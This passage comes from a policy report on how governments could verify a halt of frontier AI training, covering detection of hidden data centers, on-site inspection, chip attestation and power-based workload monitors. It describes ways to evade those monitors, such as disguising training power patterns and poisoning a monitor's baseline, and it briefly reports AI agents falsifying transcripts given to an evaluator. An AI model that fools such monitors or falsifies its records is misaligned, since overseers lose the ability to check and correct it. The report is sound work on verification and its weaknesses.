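| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

The estimate that data centers can be reliably detected only above about 10 MW is based on one open study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a small number, and a government with better cameras might well find smaller sites. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites but need access to the other country's airspace.

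Thermal images could be most useful in a halt that required the chips to stay idle, because a site that normally gives off 160 MW of heat should look very different when switched off.

Electricity records can reveal smaller sites. A training site uses about the same power day and night, whereas most businesses use much less when they are closed. Parshall looked at 796 measured buildings that average more than 50 kW, and only six had a load nearly that steady. He estimates that even 16 H100s draw about 26 kW with cooling, as much as 20 homes. Utilities have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each probably using 20 to 40 kW. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

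A steady load does not prove that a site is running AI, because cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 such mines in the United States, some drawing up to 500 MW. The larger problem is that an American agency cannot read a Chinese utility's meters unless China shares the data or somebody steals it, whereas the British Columbia utility owned the meters. Parshall's results apply to a country searching its own grid with measurements it trusts.

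### Intercepts and informants

Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages or break into the networks of AI developers, data centers and chip producers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that states already spy in these ways and could target AI. Intercepted plans might reveal what a building is for, which photographs can't show. But Koopmanschap and Barten give no minimum size for a site that signals intelligence could detect, because detection depends on signals that a careful operator can suppress.

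Human sources (spies, whistleblowers, careless employees and official interviews) are harder to suppress, and *Mechanisms* rates them as highly feasible and ready in less than a year. A large secret site would need many people who understood at least part of what it was. Electricians and network engineers would have to build it, and technicians would have to maintain it. Parshall estimates that a group of 16 chips needs hands-on repair about once a year. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need about 6,250 repairs a year, or 17 a day.

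A witness can report a secret run that no satellite could identify, but a government can't count on one coming forward. It would also have to decide whether to believe the report, and it might be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source. That would be a problem during a halt, because an accusation has to persuade the other side, or at least the accuser's own allies.

### How large a hidden data center could be

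Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively hides it, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Investigators could probably trace many of the 4.5 million chips not linked to a known company, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. The paper's rough ceiling for a hidden site is that remaining million, which would all have to be in one place.

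Even 10,000 H100s, the lower end of that range, would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization, three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With 100,000, a state could carry out the entire example run in secret.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the extreme case of hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. It finds this technically feasible but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance. Such a project would be easiest to catch during construction, by watching the few manufacturers of suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. A data center in a mine would be much easier to maintain. It might be easier to detect once running, but its builders could pass the digging off as ordinary mining or civil engineering.

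The power for a training run need not come from the public grid. *Mechanisms* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a state could conceivably generate enough in secret to run 100,000 H100s.

*AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040, assumes a still larger secret project. In one branch, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. *AI 2040* predicts that a project with so small a share of the world's compute would progress slowly and, with less confidence, that the other side would very likely detect it. These are assumptions about a world with far more chips than today's, so they are weak evidence about what either country could hide now.

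### How soon a search would find one

Parshall has published the clearest numbers on how long a search would take. They apply to a government that can send inspectors anywhere on its own territory. If someone has hidden *k* groups of chips among many ordinary businesses, and inspectors visit a random fraction *f* of those businesses, the chance that they miss every group is about (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

In one of Parshall's cases, a private group wants to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within two years. It splits the chips among 131 businesses, each large enough that the extra electricity use would not stand out. About 235,000 American sites would be large enough. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 131, inspectors must visit a fraction *f* of these sites such that (1 − *f*)¹³¹ = 0.05. That is about 2.3% of the sites over the two years, or roughly 2,650 a year. The US workplace safety agency,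 OSHA, already makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

A smaller run is harder to find. For 10²⁵ FLOP, the group would need only 13 locations, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. A 10²⁷ FLOP run at a single site would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW, and only around fifty American industrial sites could draw that much extra power without it being noticeable. All these figures depend on inspectors always finding the chips when they enter the right building. If small groups can hide inside very large businesses, the middle case would require about 6,700 visits a year instead of 2,650.

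The two-year deadline comes from how fast AI improves. A long secret run is not worth starting if someone who began later, with better chips and methods, would overtake it. The longest run worth starting lasts

*T* = 1 / (*g*ₕ + *g*ₛ + *g*ᵢ)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. If a treaty slowed all three, *T* might be about two years. At today's rates it is about four and a half months. A shorter deadline would not change the number of visits per year much, because the group would need more chips, and therefore more locations, to finish in time.

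Such a search would help each government police its own companies during a halt. It would not help find a site that the government itself was hiding, since officials could send the inspectors elsewhere. It is much harder to estimate how long a state could hide such a site from foreign intelligence agencies, because that depends on capabilities the agencies keep secret.

### Whether a site is training a model

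A government that knows where every chip is still cannot tell from a satellite image whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers. Both uses need the same buildings and produce the same kind of heat. If a halt banned training but let companies keep serving users, a company could violate it without changing anything visible from orbit.

Training a model and serving users draw power differently from one second to the next. In a typical large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, and power use drops during each exchange. Requests from users arrive at irregular times, so they don't produce this regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter could detect the difference even when the timing of the pattern drifts. In simulations, the method detected at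 least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate.

Of the eight ways tested to disguise the beat, only one worked well against the method. An operator who varied the amount of work sharply from cycle to cycle could hide up to 73% of the five-minute samples. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, the disguise took nearly twice as much compute, or more, to get the same result.

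All of this evidence is from simulated power data, and other equipment with a regular cycle could cause false alarms. The method may also miss much of post-training, because in reinforcement learning a model spends a lot of time producing answers for software to score, which is the same kind of computation as serving users. Most importantly, the meter has to take at least two readings a second, and Kimpson and colleagues place it at the data center. An outsider would need permission to install it, so the method is closer to inspections and attestation (signed reports from the chips), which an agreement would have to provide for.

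### Scattered and smaller runs

Outside detection methods depend on training runs being large and concentrated, and both are becoming less true. Developers have usually put a run's chips in one place because they need to exchange results constantly. In distributed training, groups of chips in different places each work on their own copy of the model and combine their results only occasionally, so they can use much slower connections.

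Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that nobody could hide a frontier-scale data center, but that splitting the work among many small sites would make it much harder to detect. Splitting also makes training less efficient, and the loss rises steeply for the largest runs. Investigators who find one small site might also be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run.

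*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training continues to improve, physical detection of frontier runs could become unreliable within a decade. It also reports Mueller's more skeptical argument that AI compute is simply distributed computing, and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over the world's computers. That seems too strong for the frontier runs of 2026, which still need enormous sites, but it may hold in the future if a dangerous model can be trained on a few thousand chips.

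How soon training runs become too small for satellites to detect depends largely on algorithms. Parshall estimates that training efficiency now improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a result that now takes 160 MW of H100s would take 53 MW after one year, 18 MW after two and 6 MW after three, even without better chips. The power needed would fall below the satellites' 10 MW detection limit in about two and a half years. If a halt also slowed research into training methods, so that efficiency rose by only 50% a year, reaching that limit would take nearly seven years.

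## Checking compliance inside laboratories and data centres

Observers outside a data center can't tell whether its chips are training a model or serving customers, so a government that wants to check a halt needs people or instruments inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work inside into checking whether the jobs a company has declared are what it says they are and checking whether its chips are doing anything else.

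One proposal describes six ways, or "layers", of checking compliance: security features built into chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. In principle, any one layer could check a whole agreement. The technical layers need equipment that nobody has yet tested at scale against someone determined to cheat. The other layers could start soon, but they work only if someone reveals a violation or lies unconvincingly about it.

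### Whole-lab inspection

In August 2026 Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, proposed relying mainly on human inspectors. Under their proposal, called whole-lab inspection, American inspectors would work inside Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. They could walk through offices and data centers, question employees and examine the hardware. They would also have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code repositories and compute telemetry, which is the running record of what the chips are doing. They could see about as much as the company's head of information security.

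Most of these records already exist. AI companies keep logs of experiments and of the jobs they submit to their chips, and according to Choussat and Khoja, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data. Setting up the inspection might therefore require little more than giving inspectors read access. No team could read everything, so the inspectors would direct AI agents, either the company's or trusted outside ones, to search for possible violations.

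To find a forbidden run, inspectors would start with the jobs using the most compute and ask what each one was for. They could also check that the recorded uses add up to the site's capacity. A site with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours available each day. If logged jobs, repairs and idle time account for 2.3 million, the missing 4% or so equals some 4,200 chips running all day. If those were H100s at 40% utilization, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Inspectors would therefore need fairly exact accounts, and they would have to do their own count of the chips to confirm the site's capacity.

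The same access would let inspectors check narrower rules. They could track how much compute a company uses to run its own models internally, limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, and make sure no AI system starts a training run by itself. If the halt covered post-training, they could read the training datasets and measure how much a model had improved.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 ways to check limits on research. It notes a precedent for resident inspectors, whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher also proposes that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no banned research is under way, so that a company would need more people to lie in order to cheat.

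Choussat and Khoja expect inspectors to make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. That is plausible for a large run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but smaller violations may be easier to hide. Anthropic missed a break-in when it searched its own records in July, and agents had falsified parts of the transcripts that OpenAI gave METR. Unlike those companies, which were trying to find the problem, a company trying to hide one could make its records much more misleading.

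Some research would also leave no trace in the lab. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Researchers could do work on that scale in a rented office.

### The problem of trade secrets

A Chinese inspector who can read OpenAI's code can learn how OpenAI builds its models, and an American inspector could learn the same about DeepSeek. Choussat and Khoja argue that this would change less than people think, because a country that tried to race ahead would soon lose its secrets anyway. Employees move between companies, publish research and post breakthroughs on the company Slack. Governments can also bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks and tamper with hardware before delivery.

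This argument is only partly convincing. Spies get fragments, at some risk, whereas an inspector with a login can see the current version of everything and ask an engineer to explain it. The side that is ahead also has more to lose. Every inspector's account would give thieves another way into the company, while OpenAI is tightening access to its most capable models.

Scher suggests a compromise in which an AI system reviews the code and reports only whether it breaks a rule, so the foreign inspector never sees the code. But inspectors would have to make sure that the review happened every time, and that nobody had fooled the AI system or trained it to ignore violations. Whole-lab inspection would then need some of the new technology it was meant to avoid.

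### What inspectors counted under the INF and START treaties

Choussat and Khoja's main precedent is the nuclear inspections in which Americans and Russians visited each other's bases for more than two decades. They write that inspecting work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen is possible because inspectors were able to count warheads in Siberia and North Dakota.

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each side declared its missiles, launchers and sites. Inspectors checked the declarations and watched the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles. For 13 years they could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end. Each side kept a permanent team at the gate of one of the other's missile plants to check what came out.

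The START treaties limited long-range weapons instead of banning them, so inspectors also had to count warheads. Under New START, signed in 2010, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads first, so that inspectors learned how many there were but not how they were built.

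Whole-lab inspection lacks that cover. Inspectors can count warheads while learning almost nothing about their design, but inspectors who read a company's code to see whether it trains a model also learn how the company trains models. Baker and colleagues add that host officials accompanied nuclear inspectors throughout their visits. Escorts can keep inspectors out of a room, but would find it harder to control what they remember from a code repository.

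Software is also harder to count than missiles because an engineer can copy a checkpoint in minutes and keep it on one server, while missiles are big and come from a few factories. Any banned missile found after the INF Treaty's elimination deadline was a violation, but finding a chip does not establish one, because the same chip can do both permitted and forbidden work. Under the treaty, the host had nine hours to bring inspectors to a site after they named it. That is too little time to hide much at a missile base, but a company could stop a training run, move the checkpoint and edit the logs long before inspectors arrived. Twenty visits a year would therefore not be enough, and inspectors would have to live on site or leave instruments behind.

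Chips are the nearest equivalent to missiles because inspectors can count them, record their serial numbers and watch the doors of the buildings that house them. A halt that required chips to stay switched off would resemble the INF ban, because any running chip would be a violation.

### Attestation by the chips

The technical layers are meant to serve a purpose similar to that of the covers placed over warheads during arms inspections, so that a foreign government learns only whether a company is complying. With attestation, the chip itself reports what it is running.

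The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks its system software and runs it only if it carries an approved signature (this is called secure boot). The software then computes a hash of the program and model on the chip. A hash is a short string that changes if the data changes. The chip signs the hash with its key, and an inspector can check the signature without seeing the code or the weights.

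A valid report proves that a particular chip ran a particular program. To verify a halt, inspectors would also need to know that the chip had run no training program since the deadline, so its owner must be unable to delete a report or avoid making one. Baker and colleagues outline how permanent secure boot might ensure this, but nobody has built such a system for a large cluster.

Nvidia's H100 chip already has a limited version of this, called confidential computing. Britain's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes current versions as generally unsuitable for large-scale training or for the biggest models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that dedicated features, such as a tamper-proof counter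 of a chip's operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

A state could defeat attestation by extracting the secret key from a chip and signing false reports with it. It would own the building and have all the time it needed. Chip security features also have a poor record. A graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024.

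Each country would also have to trust the other's suppliers, since Beijing would rely on reports from Nvidia's chips and Washington on reports from Huawei's. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) notes that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Hardware flaws are usually permanent, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

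### Logs and sampled re-computation

Instead of trusting the chips, inspectors could record what goes in and out of them and later repeat some of the work. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, describes a system that engineers could add to existing data centers:

1. Inspectors fit taps to the network cables, and the taps copy the traffic.
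2. The taps compute hashes of the traffic and send them, signed, to the foreign government. The data stay with the company.
3. Later, the foreign government picks some of the hashes at random, and the company has to produce the matching data. If it has changed anything, the hash will not match.
4. A guarded set of computers with no outside connection repeats the selected work and compares the results.
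5. Only the agreed answer, such as "match" or "no match," leaves the room.

To check a training run this way, inspectors would take two successive checkpoints, rerun the training from the earlier one on the recorded data, and see whether they got the later one. They need to check only a small number of the stretches between checkpoints. If 1% of the recorded stretches are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. The number of checks needed is almost the same whether the run has ten thousand stretches or a million. Cankaya argues that a state that wants to stay in the agreement has to avoid detection every time, because inspectors need to catch it only once.

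A match proves that the declared work produced the declared result, but not that the chips did nothing else, because a company could run a hidden job on the same machines and keep its traffic off the tapped cables. Inspectors could look for a hidden job by measuring electricity use, since every operation takes energy.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computation a power meter could miss. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore use less energy on the declared work and use the energy saved for hidden work. On Nvidia A100 chips, power readings alone could not rule out a hidden job equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. Operators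 may not be able to reach this worst case, but the researchers found a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41% of declared capacity.

The limit fell to 5.9% with more restrictions, including having inspectors re-run the declared work under the same conditions. If that held for a site with 100,000 H100s, it would leave room for about 4.6 × 10²⁵ undeclared operations in 90 days. That is well below the largest runs of 2026, but more than four times the EU threshold. The method seems able to catch a company that ignores a halt, but not one that secretly trains a modest model.

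A state could attack the system by leaving a cable untapped, carrying data out of the building, or forging training records that pass the test. It could also rehearse on a copy of the equipment until an attack worked. Cankaya therefore wants guards, cameras and inspectors to watch the doors and the wiring.

Chips can get slightly different results by adding the same numbers in a different order, so the re-run has to allow small differences. A failed match could mean fraud, a faulty memory chip or a bug in the checking software, so a cheat could claim that fraud was an honest mistake. The agreement will collapse if the governments treat every mismatch as cheating, but it will deter nobody if they accept every excuse. Cankaya proposes that they agree beforehand on steps for investigating a mismatch, with more disclosure at each step, but no such procedure exists yet.

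The equipment is at the pilot stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a design for a tap that needs no processor both sides trust, and estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot re-computation system on one rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes tests on two servers with eight H100s each. An independent team will try to break the system and will publish the results even if the attack succeeds. These are sensible experiments, but a frontier training site has thousands of such servers.

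### Network limits

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by restricting the connections between chips. They would divide a data centre into pods, leave the connections within each pod unchanged, and allow only a slow link between pods. Scher (2025) explains in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that chips in a large run must constantly exchange results, whereas separate pods can serve users with very little communication between them.

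If a model has a trillion weights and each pod sends one two-byte number per weight, every exchange involves 2 terabytes of data. Over a link of 1 gigabyte per second, a limit that the US Commerce Department once raised for discussion, the transfer takes about 33 minutes. A typical large training run makes an exchange about once a second, so such a link would slow it almost to a halt. The same link could easily carry the text that passes between a model and its users.

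Limiting the speed of network links would make frontier training harder, but would not detect it. Inspectors would have to check that there were no faster links and that nobody added one later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates limits outside the chips as achievable in the near term, but calls limits built into chips speculative. It also found no published analysis of what speed limit would stop frontier training without affecting other heavy computing.

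A state could get around the limit with the distributed training methods that also help it hide small sites. Suppose the pods exchange results only every 500 steps and compress them to a quarter of their size. Each exchange then takes about eight minutes, roughly as long as the training between exchanges, so the run would go at half speed or better. Developers have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small, but the limit would become less useful every year. It may also do little against reinforcement learning, because much of it is the same kind of work as serving users.

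### Telling training from inference

If companies are allowed to keep serving customers during a halt, inspectors need to distinguish that work from training. Network traffic can help, because the data exchanges that give a training run its regular power pattern also appear as large bursts on the network cables. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software using network traffic, power and chip activity has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That test did not involve operators trying to hide their training, who could send dummy data between bursts or use training methods that communicate less.

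Most of the measured tests of 2026 used electrical signals instead. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 to record its current while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. The probe belongs to the inspector, so the operator can't fake its readings in software. Training stands out mainly because the current drops when the chip updates the weights.

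Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari had earlier used the readings that chips report about themselves. Collecting these readings takes no extra equipment, but an operator who controls the software can replay old ones.

Both teams trained their software on examples of cheating, so it may not catch methods missing from those examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried to avoid this by recording only permitted work on the operator's own chip and flagging anything that looked different. Kimpson's software detected all 188 short bursts of training hidden among users' requests, usually within about three seconds.

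| Test | What it measured | Result | Where it failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from nine types of chip | 98% accuracy | Detected 43% of training under the hardest disguise |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one H200, in 5-second recordings | 97% accuracy | Detected 48–88% under one disguise, and at least 98% after the researchers added a rule for it |
| Kimpson | Current to one H200, recorded for 23 hours | Flagged at least 99.9% of training, including five disguises | Detection of one kind of hidden training fell to zero when the sample of permitted work contained some training |

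Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm level was enough to cause the failure in Kimpson's test, and the monitor raised no alarm. Testing it with a known example of ordinary training did not expose the problem, because the monitor still recognized it. A person on site or another reliable instrument would again have to make sure that the operator ran only permitted work while the inspectors recorded their sample.

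False alarms would be a problem at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 an hour. A large run should set off alarms on many chips at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, but nobody has measured how well this works. Kimpson's test model also had only 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model.

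Disguising training slows it, by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. A company that trained at half speed might gain too little during a halt of a few weeks to justify the risk of discovery, but it might gain a lot over several years.

### Whether the tools are ready

People who disagree about readiness mostly agree on what the equipment can do. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on data center computation, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They were less confident about detecting and responding to computing emergencies, the category closest to a prepared halt. They rated that "No" for today and "Maybe" after the same effort. *AViD Workshop 2026* found that many verification methods were not yet ready for use at scale. Choussat and Khoja accept that privacy-preserving tools can't yet withstand a hostile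 state, but they don't think a deal needs them.

The two sides differ on how much secrecy an agreement has to preserve. Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that the rules might cover secret military and intelligence work and that states would insist on protecting it. Those assumptions rule out giving inspectors access to everything. Harack and colleagues regard checks that rely on people as quick to set up but too unreliable to support an agreement alone. Cankaya goes further and would eliminate manual inspection wherever possible, partly because the system would have to screen millions of jobs a day.

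Choussat and Khoja assume instead that both governments will be frightened enough to give inspectors total access to their companies. If so, inspections could start long before the equipment is ready. But a prepared halt is supposed to be negotiated and signed before the danger appears, when governments that are not yet frightened have little reason to agree.

The two plans also overlap more than the debate suggests. Cankaya's system still needs people to guard the building and inspect the cables, and whole-lab inspection relies on AI systems to read the logs. Under either plan, foreigners would work inside the data centers. The dispute is over whether they may read the company's code and messages. An agreement could start by letting them count chips, watch doors and read meters without giving them a login.

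How inspectors could check compliance depends on what the halt allows. If all the listed chips had to stay idle, guards and ordinary power meters could probably confirm compliance now, because an idle chip uses far less power than a busy one. If companies could keep serving customers, the halt would be much cheaper, but inspectors would need either the companies' records or monitoring equipment that so far exists only in small tests.

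Governments have tested such equipment together before. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Amodo cites the experiment as a model for AI. In a modest equivalent, engineers from both countries could try to cheat the same monitor on one rack of chips. They would need no access to anyone's frontier model, and each government would learn how the equipment fails before having to rely on it.

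## How long a halt would last and how it would end

After inspectors had confirmed that the listed training runs had stopped, the two governments would still have to agree on when to restart them. Proposals differ widely. Some advocates of pacing want an emergency deal of about three months while negotiators work on a better one. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) by ten years. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date and might have to last for decades.

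### Three designs

The emergency deal would begin when an American president became convinced that AI might soon escape human control. The president would spend two to four weeks meeting with company heads, security advisers and the Chinese government. Both countries would then strictly limit the largest data centers so that nobody could train a model capable of recursive self-improvement. American companies would sign a voluntary charter and check each other's compliance. The limits would last about three months, while negotiators prepared a durable deal involving Congress and other countries.

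Scher and colleagues would instead ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP from the day their treaty took effect. That limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. The treaty would also ban research into better training methods. Without that ban, efficiency might keep improving threefold a year, and after five years a run at the limit would produce a model that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.

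In the scenario *AI 2040*, Washington proposes a deal in the late 2020s because it is alarmed by new models. Both countries pause new training, declare their chips and move nearly all of them to sites the other can audit. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that training then resumes under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate, and that they pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the most brilliant humans. They use those systems for safety research until about 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year," according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

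| | Emergency deal | Draft treaty | *AI 2040* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What starts it | A president's alarm | The treaty taking effect | Washington's alarm at new models, then a deal |
| What it bans | Training at the largest data centers that could lead to recursive self-improvement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research into better methods | At first all new training, later any model above a shared ceiling |
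| How long it lasts | About three months, then a longer deal | No end date | About ten years, with slow development for much of that time |
| Who permits a restart | Not settled | Washington and Beijing, by consensus | Washington and Beijing, by bargaining |
| What follows a breach | Not settled | Questions, then sanctions, then force as a last resort | Each side can destroy the other's data centers |

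None of these designs is quite a prepared halt. The treaty restricts training whether or not anyone has found a danger, while the other two designs leave negotiation until after one is found. But the treaty does include a limited prepared halt for the runs it permits. If monitoring of an approved run reveals worrying abilities or behavior, the treaty's technical body can pause that run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe. Similar models would then have to stop too, which the Conditional AI Safety Treaty does not require.

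Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once. They sketch six stages, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. In the first, the United States and China issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The second adds secure channels between senior officials, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 covers part of this stage. In the third, the two countries negotiate limits and test ways to check them. The limits apply only from the fourth stage. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence.

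### Thirteen days or five years

Supporters of an emergency deal think the moment of decision will resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis more than the making of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took three years to negotiate and two more to come into force. In October 1962, President Kennedy and about fifteen advisers had thirteen days, incomplete information and a poor idea of what Moscow intended.

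A president who feared losing control of AI would not wait five years for better tools, and would rely on what officials already trusted, such as spies, satellites, inspectors and export records. Supporters want researchers to focus on tools that would work in the first few weeks, and say chips with elaborate security features can come later, when far more people would be working on them. They estimate that fewer than 100 people now work full time on checking AI agreements, and that a government in a crisis might multiply that number by a hundred or more.

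The comparison with the Cuban missile crisis seems right about how leaders would decide, but it is less helpful on how they would check the result. American aircraft had photographed the missiles in Cuba and could watch ships carry them away. Even so, Kennedy kept up the naval blockade until November 20, more than three weeks after the thirteen-day crisis ended, while the two sides settled the removal of Soviet bombers.

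An interim AI deal would need a condition that inspectors can easily see. For example, they could walk through the largest data centers and confirm that no high-speed network equipment connected the racks of chips. That would rule out a large pre-training run without revealing anything about a company's code. Companies could still use the chips to continue research with smaller experiments.

The plan also depends on Beijing joining within weeks, although China left American calls unanswered in the crises of 1999 and 2001. In those same weeks, officials would have to decide which companies and what work the halt would cover and what would end it. They could settle most of that beforehand, which is the main argument for preparing a halt instead of improvising one.

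### What three months would buy

METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that trend continued, a halt would avoid growth by a factor of

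2^(length of halt ÷ doubling time) = 2^(3 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1.8

The best public models can manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the current trend continued, that limit would reach about 48 hours three months later. A one-year halt would prevent a roughly tenfold increase in task length.

This assumes that progress stops completely, with no post-training, no AI research inside the companies and no new methods. If a three-month halt only cut the pace by half, it would prevent about a 1.3-fold gain. Companies might also catch up afterward, using ideas they had saved up. If they advanced 50% faster than before, they would be back on the old trend six months after a complete three-month halt ended.

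Three months is enough to investigate one serious incident, since the reports on the Hugging Face attack took about half that time. It is probably too short to set up verification for a longer deal. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology *AI 2040* relies on is one to two years away. Scher and colleagues allow 120 days just to locate, list and gather the chips, which is longer than the interim deal itself.

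Their timetable starts with the sites that matter most. They would register clusters of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10 and those of 100 by day 100. An interim deal could therefore cover the sites where frontier training happens, though the governments would probably have to renew it several times before a lasting agreement was ready.

### How much time safety would need

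How much a halt of a few months would help depends on how hard the safety problem is. In an essay published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." Lifland (2026) responds in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Amodei seems to think measures inside the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with confidence.

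Lifland would therefore have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Washington alone would decide when this halt ended. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, had already argued in August for starting with the United States. They pointed out that slowing American companies would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy or steal.

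Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would prepare for a long pause, since leaders could always end it early. They also reject counting on AI systems to do the safety research in a short pause, because early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem and more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. *AI 2040* relies on AI systems for this research, but gives them years to do it and keeps them under close guard.

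A halt can also last too long. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years, so a longer halt would have to include other countries. The AI Futures Project worries more about secret projects. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan says that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal.

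The 98.5% figure looks optimistic. Epoch AI has located only about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, although governments could also demand sales records and send inspectors. Even if governments located 98.5% of today's chips, about 300,000 would remain unlocated, enough for three sites of 100,000.

Better algorithms also limit how long a halt could last, because training a dangerous model might eventually take no more hardware than a university owns. Alexander adds that a long delay would postpone any help from AI against other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. These limits suggest a halt of a decade or two at most. But the AI Futures Project considers a much longer and more complete pause, which it calls Plan S, a serious alternative and possibly a better one.

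### Evidence for a restart

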